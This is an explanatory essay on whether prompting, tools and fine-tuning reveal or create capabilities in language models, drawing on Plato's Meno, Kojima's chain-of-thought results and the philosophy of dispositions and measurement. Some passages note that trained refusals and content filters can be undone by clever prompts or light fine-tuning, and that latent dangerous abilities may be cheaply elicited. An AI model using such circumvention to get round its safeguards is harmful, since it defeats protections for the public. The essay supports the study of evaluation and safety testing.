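# Whether Better Evaluation Methods Reveal or Create Capabilities in AI Models

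## The question, and how language models are tested

An AI model's score on a test depends partly on the model and partly on the test. Researchers who reword a question, connect the model to a calculator or train it briefly on similar problems often see its score rise, sometimes severalfold, but they disagree about what the increase means. The model may already have had the ability and the earlier test missed it, or the new procedure may have supplied part of the ability. The answer affects what anyone can conclude when a model fails a test, including a test for a dangerous ability.

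A version of the question appears in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (*Plato: Meno*) dates to about 385 BCE. Meno, a young aristocrat visiting Athens, doubts that anyone can search for what he does not already know. Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth, so research and learning are "wholly recollection" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). He offers to prove this with one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never had a geometry lesson.

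Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, and Socrates leads him to work out that this gives an area of sixteen. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. (The answer is 2√2, or about 2.83 feet.) Socrates adds three more squares to make one large square, and draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square. Under questioning, the boy counts four half-squares inside the tilted square and two in the original, concludes that the tilted square has an area of eight square feet, and identifies the diagonal as its side.

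Socrates claims that he only asked and never taught, and Meno agrees that every answer came from the boy's own head. This is partly true, since the boy does the arithmetic and gives up two wrong answers because of consequences he worked out himself. But he never proposes the diagonal; Socrates draws it. The boy also says yes rather easily. When Socrates asks whether four lines of four feet will enclose eight square feet, he agrees, though they enclose sixteen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that Socrates asks leading questions and even shows the boy the answer in the form of a question, but holds that the boy came to see how the answer followed from his own earlier beliefs.

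In *Anamnesis in the Meno*, Vlastos (1965) denies that Plato credits the boy with latent knowledge of the theorem. On his interpretation, the boy can extend what he already knows by seeing logical relations. That seems the most plausible account of the scene, in which the boy reasons about a construction that Socrates supplies. Socrates concedes that the boy does not yet know the theorem and would need to be asked the same questions again in different forms. Nobody gives the boy a second problem without a drawing, which would have been better evidence than Meno's agreement.

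### Five words and an arithmetic score

A well-known modern counterpart comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which mainly used text-davinci-002, a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. A language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. On MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, the model got 17.7% right when the researchers asked for the answer directly. They then added "Let's think step by step" after each question, and the model wrote out reasoning steps. The researchers fed the question and those steps back in with a line asking for the final number, and 78.7% of the answers were right. On GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

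The five words contain no arithmetic, which suggests that the model supplied most of what the higher score required. Kojima and colleagues also tried fifteen other phrases on MultiArith. The eight that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 77.3%, while the seven misleading or irrelevant ones, including "Abrakadabra!" at 15.5%, scored between 9.3% and 18.8%, so simply adding text did not help. The five words did not work in small models either, so their effect depended on a model that could use them. The researchers wrote of knowledge "hidden inside LLMs" (large language models).

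Even if all of this is accepted, the word "hidden" can be disputed, because the added sentence changed the task. A model that has to answer at once must do every step of the calculation before it produces any text, whereas a model that writes out its working can build on intermediate results. The 17.7% and the 78.7% may therefore both be accurate measurements of the same model under two conditions. The gain was also far from universal. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. And OpenAI had not published the details of the training data, which Kojima and colleagues list as a limitation, so nobody outside the company could check how much similar worked arithmetic the data contained.

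### How developers train a model and testers score it

The program uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Large models have billions of weights, which store whatever the model retains from training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. When it makes errors, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make better predictions more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

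All training after pretraining is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers further adjust the weights using a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

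A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The user supplies a prompt, which is the text to continue, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling means picking at random according to the probabilities, which makes answers vary from one run to the next. Kojima and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes this variation. Either way, the text produced so far becomes part of the input for the next step, which is how writing out intermediate steps can help.

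A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers; MultiArith and GSM8K are both benchmarks. Many need only one prompt and one reply per task, but tests of agents are more complicated. An agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The harness is the software that runs this loop, carries out the tool calls and stores the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that a test of an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. It also warns that if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than the model's inability. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring code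 looked for it in one particular place.

A score always depends on the test as well as the model's weights, and how much each contributes has changed since 2022. Developers now fine-tune models for written step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so many models now have a habit that Kojima and colleagues had to prompt for. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the study's 36 models gained 2.7 points from chain of thought compared with when it was only asked to answer without working, and 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to answer directly. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in writing when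 it was supposed to answer directly. A reported gain can therefore depend as much on how the experimenter built the poorer test as on the better one.

### Six ways to make a test more sensitive

A sensitive test registers what a cruder one misses. Testers who suspect that a low score understates a model have roughly six options, here in order of how far they intervene:

1. Finer scoring. The tester keeps the model's answers and grades them differently, for example by giving partial credit for a long sum with one wrong digit.
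2. More samples. The tester draws several answers to each task and counts the task as solved if any of them is correct. The chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is pass@k. A model that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a pass@3 of about 98%, though it gets all three attempts right only 42% of the time.
3. Better prompts. The tester rewords the request or adds examples to it. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), an automatic search found a longer variant of Kojima's sentence that took the same model from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith.
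4. Room for written reasoning. The tester lets the model produce working before its answer. Kojima's sentence was a new prompt that also had this effect.
5. Tools. The tester connects the model to a calculator, a search engine or a computer, usually through a harness.
6. Changed weights. The tester trains the model further, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and then tests it again.

Testers can make an evaluation more sensitive in three ways. They can use finer scoring and repeated sampling to get more information about the model's behaviour without changing it. They can also change the conditions by giving the same weights a new prompt, space to reason or a set of tools. Finally, they can fine-tune the model, but this changes the weights, so strictly speaking they are then measuring a different model.

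The order also doesn't show how much the tester supplies. A prompt can contain the answer, and fine-tuning may use a single example. Kojima and colleagues got 33.8% on MultiArith with a prompt that gave eight sample questions with only their answers, and 93.0% when the samples included worked reasoning. Neither prompt changes the weights, but the worked samples give the model a method as well as a format. Socrates also changed only what the boy saw and heard, but he supplied the diagonal by drawing it for the boy.

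### Two readings of a higher score

When a model's score jumps, the model may already have had the capability (roughly, what it would reliably succeed at under stated conditions), but the earlier test failed to show it. On this reading, the capability was latent and the better test elicited it. Alternatively, the gain may depend on something substantial that the model lacked until the test or the training supplied it, in which case the procedure created or taught the capability. Both readings accept that the score rose, and each may partly explain the same rise.

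The earlier score cannot be used to tell whether a better evaluation method revealed a capability or created it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that elicitation and teaching can start from identical performance, because a model with a latent capability may fail in the same way as one without it.

According to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly*, the education researchers Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave ChatGPT-4 Plato's puzzle of doubling a square, and it answered with algebra. It produced the solution using the diagonal only after they expressed disappointment that it had not given an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet when they asked about Plato's dialogue, it gave a full account of it. Elicitation is therefore a safe description of what happened with the square, because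 the solution was already in the model and the first prompts had not drawn it out. The researchers then asked for a triangle of double the size. ChatGPT returned to algebra and reached a correct geometrical answer after more prompting. Nobody can tell from the conversation alone whether those later prompts drew out a method or supplied part of one.

The difference matters most for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon. If the ability is latent, a person with little money may need only a better prompt or a handful of training examples to bring it out, and a developer who trusted the test will have released a model with that ability without knowing it. If someone would have to teach the model the ability, Donoway and colleagues expect the barrier to be higher and more predictable. A companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports experiments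 in which elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits in a single example. This pattern is not guaranteed, since a latent ability may require a prompt that nobody finds, and teaching may be easy for someone who already has good training data. Developers have had to act under this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several of them released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

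## What it is for a model to have a capability

Each reading of a higher score rests on a short argument. The argument that the better test revealed a capability runs as follows:

1. The tester did not change the model's weights.
2. A model's weights fix its capabilities.
3. So the model already had the capability, and the tester found it.

The argument that the better test created the capability is slightly longer:

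1. The model failed under all earlier conditions.
2. To have a capability is to succeed reliably under the relevant conditions.
3. The tester supplied a new condition, and the model then succeeded.
4. So the capability is new.

All of these premises sound reasonable, yet the conclusions conflict. Either some premise is false or "capability" means different things in the two arguments.

### Testing the premises

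The first premise of the argument that better evaluation methods reveal capabilities is true unless the tester trains the model further, in which case the argument fails.

The claim that weights fix capabilities is harder to assess because "capability" can be understood in two ways. Suppose a tester connects one of two identical copies of a model to a calculator, and only that copy can then multiply twenty-digit numbers reliably. Both copies have the same weights, so the claim is false if "capability" includes what a model can do with its equipment. The claim is more plausible if "capability" covers only what the model does unaided, but it still doesn't show that a model could already do everything it appears to do when prompted. The weights fix even how a model would respond to a prompt that contains the answer. A model that copies a proof from its prompt had the weights to do so before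 anyone wrote the prompt, but this doesn't mean it could already prove the theorem.

The argument that better evaluation methods create capabilities assumes that the model lacked the capability before testers used the new method. Testers can almost never show this, because they know only that the model failed under the conditions they tried, which are a tiny share of possible prompts. When Kojima and colleagues asked their model for answers directly, its low score was no evidence of how it would perform with the added sentence that later raised the score.

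It is also unclear how often a model must succeed at a task to count as doing it reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of a model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. If it later solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, the paper treats the change as a loss of capability. If it still solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, the paper treats the change as a loss of reliability. Defining capability as success on every attempt would imply that the model in the second case has lost all nine capabilities, which seems too strict.

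The most serious problem is the word "relevant". If the new condition is relevant, the model already had the capability, because it would have succeeded earlier had anyone supplied that condition. Success under an irrelevant condition doesn't show that the model has the capability at all, old or new. The argument works only if the relevant conditions are the ones the model is actually in, because those changed when the tester intervened. Philosophers recognise abilities that a person gains and loses as circumstances change, but they distinguish these from abilities that don't depend on circumstances in this way.

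### Kinds of ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. She has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to do it. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. Someone who drives her to a court and hands her a racquet gives her the specific ability and lets her show the general ability she already had. The argument that better evaluation methods create capabilities is therefore sound for specific abilities, and the argument that they reveal capabilities is sound for general ones, provided the new evaluation condition is like being handed a racquet. If she had never played and the new condition were a year of lessons, the lessons would create the general ability too.

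The same entry separates narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal make-up, from wide ones, which also depend on its surroundings. Two copies of the same weights therefore have the same narrow abilities, whatever tools people give them. If "capability" means narrow ability, the weights fix a model's capabilities, and the argument that better evaluation reveals them is sound for any success that depended only on the weights. If it means wide ability, a tester can create a capability by giving the model a calculator. When a model multiplies with a calculator, its score reflects both a wide ability to multiply and a narrow ability to use a calculator, without separating them.

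In another sense of "able", people can do whatever they in fact do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Philosophers call this a simple ability, as opposed to an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model named UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text that a real language model can produce, so it has the simple ability to write a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits in its output. No tester could create that ability, because UNIFORM had it from the start. For simple abilities, then, the argument that evaluation reveals capabilities is sound, but only trivially. The argument that evaluation creates capabilities is stronger for intentional abilities,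 because a tester who supplies information can give a model control over a result it could previously reach only by luck.

Finally, an ability can be more or less local. The tennis player might be able to serve only when there is hardly any wind and the court is in perfect condition. A model has a very local ability if it solves a kind of problem only when the prompt has one exact wording. Many surprising results from prompting may be best described as revealing a real ability that is narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

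### Being able to learn and already knowing

In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes two senses in which someone can potentially be a knower, and the distinction applies directly to the argument that better evaluations reveal capabilities. A person who has never studied grammar is potentially a knower because human beings can learn grammar. A person who has studied grammar but is not thinking about it is also potentially a knower, because he can use his knowledge whenever he wants if nothing prevents him. The untaught person has to change by learning, while the grammarian only has to start using what he already knows. Both differ from someone who is using the knowledge now, for instance to recognise a particular letter A.

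If a test reveals a capability, the model already had the knowledge before the test, like the grammarian, but if the test creates the capability, the model was only able to learn it, like the untaught person. Unchanged weights don't show which description is correct, because a model's weights determine both what it knows and what it could learn from a prompt.

Having an ability is different from being able to learn it. The two are easy to tell apart in people, because learning leaves a lasting change, but a language model can go from one to the other within a single prompt. Suppose a tester invents a language, puts its grammar and vocabulary in the prompt and asks for a translation. If the model translates correctly, its weights have not changed, but it could not have translated the sentence without the lesson, and it loses the ability once the lesson is no longer in its input. Before the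 lesson, the model had the impressive but different ability to learn such languages.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of it. Lapses of memory and attention impair performance without removing competence. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to an imaginary man named Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. They regard changes in prompts and sampling in the same way, as changes in how a tester brings out a competence that stays constant.

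Harding and Sharadin also cite Firestone (2020), who applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of humans and machines. Testing two systems under identical conditions may be unfair, because those conditions can hold back one more than the other. Harding and Sharadin conclude that testers who compare two models should look for the conditions under which each does best, even if that means a different prompt for each.

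*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a version of this split in models that handle images as well as text. It breaks a task into steps and compares a model's success on one step under different conditions. "Natural capability" is the chance of success when the tester supplies nothing. "Intrinsic capability" is the chance of success when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps it depends on. For example, if a model misreads a chart and then gets a calculation wrong, a tester can give it the right numbers and see whether it calculates correctly. A gap between the two scores is good evidence that the model could do the later step but was prevented by errors in earlier ones, though it is not evidence that the model can do the whole task.

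Someone who claims that a model has a hidden competence can blame every failure on poor test conditions. The claim therefore needs independent evidence, such as an obstacle that the tester can name and remove, or some structure inside the model that would explain success. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, understood as a causal structure that explains what they do. If so, competence would be a fact about the inside of a model, which researchers could in principle check without waiting for the model to perform well.

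### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin ask exactly what it means for a model to have a capability. They start from what they take to be the usual view among researchers, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. This view allows a capable model to perform poorly under bad conditions, but it also counts coincidental successes as capabilities. If a prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies 57, the reply is correct but is no evidence that the model can add.

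Their solution borrows from an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would succeed at it by trying. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed by "trying." In full, there must be at least one set of background conditions under which, reliably across the questions that test X, the model succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X.

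They use "the model" to mean only the mathematical function that the architecture and weights define. They count everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the sampling method, the prompt, and any content filters or tools. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Their guiding rule is that whatever testers hold fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model, and they think that very elaborate scaffolding, such as long chains of calls to a model, makes a new one. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) lets testers draw the boundary around the bare model, the model with its filters or the whole product, as long as they say which.

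The word "try" suggests a mind, so Harding and Sharadin replace it with a test of behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at X if it meets two conditions:

- The output changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to X.
- The output stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that does not matter to X.

To test addition, a tester might change 23 to 24 in "What is 23 + 34?" and expect a different answer, then reword the original question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" and expect the same answer. A model instructed to say 57 will still say 57 when the number changes. One instructed to say any number between 50 and 60 will probably change its answer when the wording changes. In both cases, something other than addition better explains the original correct answer.

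To evaluate a model, the tester asks it many questions under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that was not an attempt to answer. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

The problem of coincidence arises in real research. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and its performance dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of causes and effects. The analysis explains why neither high score would establish that the model had the capability the benchmark was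 meant to measure.

Still, the behavioural test needs refinement. Changing 23 + 34 to 22 + 35 is relevant to addition, but the right answer is still 57, so the tester has to pick changes that alter the answer. The rule for discarding outputs could also make a fragile model look more capable than it is. If a model adds correctly under one wording and fails under a slightly different one, its outputs do not count as attempts, so the tester discards the evidence of fragility. Harding and Sharadin recognise part of this problem and warn against drawing conclusions when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions.

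A deeper difficulty is that the analysis requires only one good set of background conditions for a model to have a capability. The requirement that the model be "trying" is meant partly to exclude prompts that simply give away the answer, and it does, but it doesn't exclude prompts that teach a method. In the example of the invented language, the translation changes when the sentence does and stays the same under a harmless rewording of the request, so the model is trying to translate, and it succeeds. The analysis then implies that the model could translate the language before anyone had invented it. That is hard to accept, and it suggests that the analysis describes what a model can do with the best available help. A safety tester may want to know this, but it does not separate revealing a capability from creating one.

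### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers have found similar problems in analyses of dispositions, properties such as fragility that a thing can have without ever showing them. On the obvious analysis, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if somebody struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out three kinds of counterexample, and each has a close parallel in AI model testing.

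C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device called an electro-fink. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead when nothing is touching it. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. In finkish cases like these, the test gives or removes the disposition.

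Fine-tuning can be a fink, meaning that the test itself can create or remove the ability it is meant to detect. Suppose a tester checks whether a model can translate from a language that was absent from its training data by training it on a million translated sentences. The original model would succeed if tested this way, even though it lacked the ability. A careless tester could also damage an ability the model already had by fine-tuning it on wrong answers. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by treating the fine-tuned model as a different model. They add that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

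David Lewis offered a more general repair in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). He required the object to have some internal property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. A dead wire that stayed as it was would not conduct, so it is not live. For fine-tuning, the question becomes whether the model's behavior afterward is caused mostly by something that was in the model from the beginning and survived the training. That seems to be the right question, although a score alone cannot answer it.

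Lewis's repair does not deal with a lesson in the prompt, because the weights stay unchanged and combine with the lesson to cause the success. Another of his strategies, specifying the stimulus more precisely, works better. The model is disposed to translate when given a sentence together with a grammar, but not when given the sentence alone. Whether it "can translate" therefore has no single answer unless we specify whether the prompt includes the grammar.

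A mask blocks a disposition without removing it. Mark Johnston (1992) gave the example of a fragile glass that would not break if struck because it is in protective packing. Harding and Sharadin point out that a content filter is a mask when it stops harmful answers before users see them. The model keeps its general ability to produce the answers, but the model and filter together lack it. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a glass in a box, and note that a hard enough shake can still break the glass.

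A model that has learned to refuse is a harder case, because what blocks the behavior is now part of the model itself. Harding and Sharadin think that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training, mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not how often it succeeds when it tries. They point out that clever prompts and a little fine-tuning can undo the refusals. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model is unable to do something. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. The two are worth measuring together, since *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) predicted success on tasks better with both than with capabilities alone.

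Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal. The Stanford entry reports that Sungho Choi denies it, holding that an object is not fragile if its own internal structure would stop it from breaking. Randolph Clarke, Lauren Ashwell and others argue that internal finks or masks are possible. If Choi is right, a model that would refuse every possible prompt lacks the harmful capability. Harding and Sharadin also lean towards saying that training a model to refuse this perfectly would remove the capability. The dispute matters less for real models, whose refusals have been far from perfect, but it affects how to describe a model that never complies with any prompt until it is fine-tuned on ten examples. Choi's approach would suggest that the fine-tuning created the capability, while most testers would want to say that it removed an obstacle.

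A mimic, the opposite of a mask, makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a Hater of Styrofoam within earshot tears the dish apart on hearing it. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a test mimics the ability to work them out. So does a model whose software sends every sum to a calculator before the model processes it, although people disagree about how far a model's tools should count towards its capabilities.

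Lewis replied that breaking is a sign of fragility only if it happens by a direct and standard process. This helps less with neural networks, because nobody has established the standard process by which a model adds. Mimics can also be hard to detect. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), researchers built artificial agents with known abilities and tried to infer those abilities from patterns of success and failure. One ability was object permanence, which means keeping track of things out of sight. The method described an agent correctly in about 75% of cases and was very good at identifying the cause of failure in agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness. It could not detect the "fraudsters", which followed rules such as going to where the reward was last visible. Perturbation tests will work only if the tester thinks of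 a case where the trick and the ability lead to different answers.

These counterexamples have led some philosophers to give up the simple conditional. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A packed glass is still fragile, because it would break in most cases where somebody strikes it. Romy Jaster (2020) gives a similar account of human abilities, based on how often a person succeeds across the relevant situations in which she intends to. If an AI model succeeds reliably with one strange prompt out of thousands, Harding and Sharadin would credit it with the capability, but on a proportional account, the model would barely have it. The weakness of proportional accounts is that someone has to decide which cases to count and how heavily. A tester who counts the prompts of ordinary users will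 get a different answer from one who counts the prompts of a determined attacker.

### Whether a model can try

Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised another objection in the 1960s to any analysis in terms of trying. Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who cannot bring himself to reach for one. He would succeed if he tried, but he cannot try, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. The same problem arises for a model that never attempts a harmful task.

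Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), which requires some practically available action such that, if the person tried it, she would do the thing in question. The Stanford entry on abilities objects that this leaves "practically available" unexplained. Harding and Sharadin can explain it for language models: an action is available to the extent that the model gives a high probability to the outputs that would count as performing it. The drawback is that availability then comes in degrees. An output with a probability of one in a million is nearly unavailable to a person with one attempt but quite available to a company that can make ten million.

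Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that the objection about red sweets still applies to the amended analysis. He also points out that people use "can" and "is able to" when talking about things that cannot try to do anything. A warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, and physicists hoped that a detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be able to detect the Higgs boson. An analysis that makes trying essential therefore seems to be about the wrong thing. Harding and Sharadin have a partial answer, since their "trying" requires no intentions and refers only to what best explains an output. But if "trying" no longer implies agency, the analysis may not need the word.

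Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different objection in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*. The conditional analysis can imply that one person is able to save some miners and another is not, even though each could do something that would amount to saving the miners and neither has saving them as an option. Schwarz thinks that accounts based on success rates, such as Jaster's, have the same fault. For an AI model, having a correct answer among its possible outputs is different from being able to choose that answer because it is correct.

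Voudouris and colleagues define a capability without reference to trying, as a disposition whose probability of manifesting varies with the demands of a task. For a propensity, the probability varies with the incentives. They write this probability as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. To measure a capability for arithmetic, a tester would keep the system fixed and vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The resulting curve or surface would show where the system begins to fail, and the tester would not need to explain why.

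This account removes much of the puzzle about prompts. Two scores from the same system under different conditions are two points on one surface, and the system had the whole surface from the beginning. If a tester adds a tool, Voudouris and colleagues would say the result is a different system with capabilities of its own. The account also fits the idea that capability comes in degrees better than the idea that a model either has it or doesn't. But it treats a lesson in the prompt as another feature of the situation, so the surface includes what the model can do after being taught. A tester has to mark those regions separately.

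Testers also need a theory to know which features to vary. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which properties of mathematical problems make them difficult for language models, or which properties of a cybersecurity task affect performance. Without that knowledge, a tester who changes a prompt and sees a higher score cannot be sure whether the change made the task easier, made the model more likely to attempt it, or supplied part of the solution.

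## When an instrument detects something and when it produces it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing pressure gauge broke down. He had to invent new gauges without a trusted one to check them against. A tester whose new prompt raises a model's score is in a similar position.

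### What a test measures

Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations for measuring it, a view known as operationalism. Laying a ruler along a field and timing a beam of light to the moon are different operations, so strictly they involve different concepts of length. Bridgman let physicists use one name for both as long as the methods agreed wherever both could apply. Kojima and colleagues' two ways of asking fail this condition, because the same model scored very differently on the same problems. An operationalist would say that they measured two different things, so there was no single capability that the direct question missed and the better prompt revealed or created.

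This avoids the dispute but creates serious problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a method of measurement defines its concept, the method is automatically valid. Even a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the training data would be a perfectly valid measure of the capability it defined. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that a separate concept for every procedure would break science into unmanageable pieces. Testers usually want to know what a model will do outside the test, so they need a concept of capability that covers more than one procedure. Despite these objections, Bridgman's practical advice to specify every detail of a procedure still holds, because any detail may turn out to matter.

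Realists hold that the attribute a test measures exists independently of the test and causes the score. In a simple version of this view, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this view, a new test reveals a capability if the capability already existed and only the score has become more responsive to it. The test creates the capability if it changes the attribute itself. If the score rises for some unrelated reason, such as a prompt that gives away the answers, the test has done neither. Realists have difficulty saying what the attribute is, however. Nobody has shown that a single thing called mathematical ability causes a model's scores on different mathematics tests.

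In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl suggested gathering evidence about an attribute that nobody can observe directly by using a network of predictions about how it should relate to other attributes and to behaviour. A test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure, depends on how well the results fit that network. If a prompt has revealed a general ability to do arithmetic, the model should also improve on new problems, different wordings, and tasks where arithmetic is only one step. If the prompt supplied a trick that suits one benchmark, the improvement should be mostly limited to that benchmark.

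Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) say that validating a measure includes showing that its values indicate the intended ones within acceptable limits. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang explains why this can look impossible. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist needs to know the temperatures, which requires a thermometer that somebody has already checked. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. The mercury thermometers therefore could not all have been right, although agreement alone did not prove that the air thermometers were.

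Testers also have no independent way to know a model's true capability, but they can run Regnault's check. Like the mercury thermometers, Kojima and colleagues' eight phrases for encouraging reasoning fail it as instruments for measuring arithmetic, because they produced widely different scores. Chang argues that scientists can still improve such instruments by using each imperfect one to help build and correct the next.

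### Created phenomena and trustworthy microscopes

Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters create phenomena. In 1879 the physicist Edwin Hall passed a current through gold leaf in a magnetic field and found a voltage across the leaf, at right angles to the current. Hacking claims this effect did not exist in a pure form until Hall built the apparatus that isolated it. Hall created the situation that produced the effect, but he did not give gold a new power, because the gold was already disposed to respond this way.

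The same experiment can therefore create a performance and reveal an ability. A model that works through a sum because a researcher added a sentence to the prompt may be doing so for the first time, but it doesn't follow that the researcher gave it the ability. That depends on how much the apparatus contributed. If Hall had wired a battery across the gold leaf, he would have measured the battery's voltage and learned nothing about gold.

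Hacking also asked why biologists trust microscopes. Electron and fluorescence microscopes showed the same small dense bodies in the same places in blood platelets. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. The argument depends on that difference. Two prompts that contain the same worked examples could easily share a flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence. Agreement between a prompt and a measurement of the model's internal activity would be much stronger evidence.

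Sometimes the procedure does produce the pattern. From the 1950s, electron microscopists saw folded pockets in the membranes of bacteria and named them mesosomes. Later researchers concluded that the chemicals used to prepare the cells had produced them. Scientists call such a result an artefact. In Carl Craver and Talia Dan-Cohen's analysis, an artefact is roughly a result that comes from the way an experiment is set up and that researchers mistake for a feature of the thing they are studying. The folds were present in the prepared cells, but researchers mistakenly thought that living bacteria had them too.

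The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin collected the strategies that experimenters use to rule out artefacts. They check that the apparatus gives the right result in cases they already understand. They eliminate plausible sources of error, change the object to see whether the reading changes as predicted, and repeat the measurement with different equipment. They also rely on a well-supported theory of how the instrument works. People who test language models can do nearly all of this, but they have no comparable theory of why a particular prompt works.

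The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that such checks could settle a real dispute. His main example, in *Changing Order* (1985), was Joseph Weber's claim around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether there were waves for it to find, and they couldn't know that without a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and thought that scientists escape it partly through social processes, not through evidence alone.

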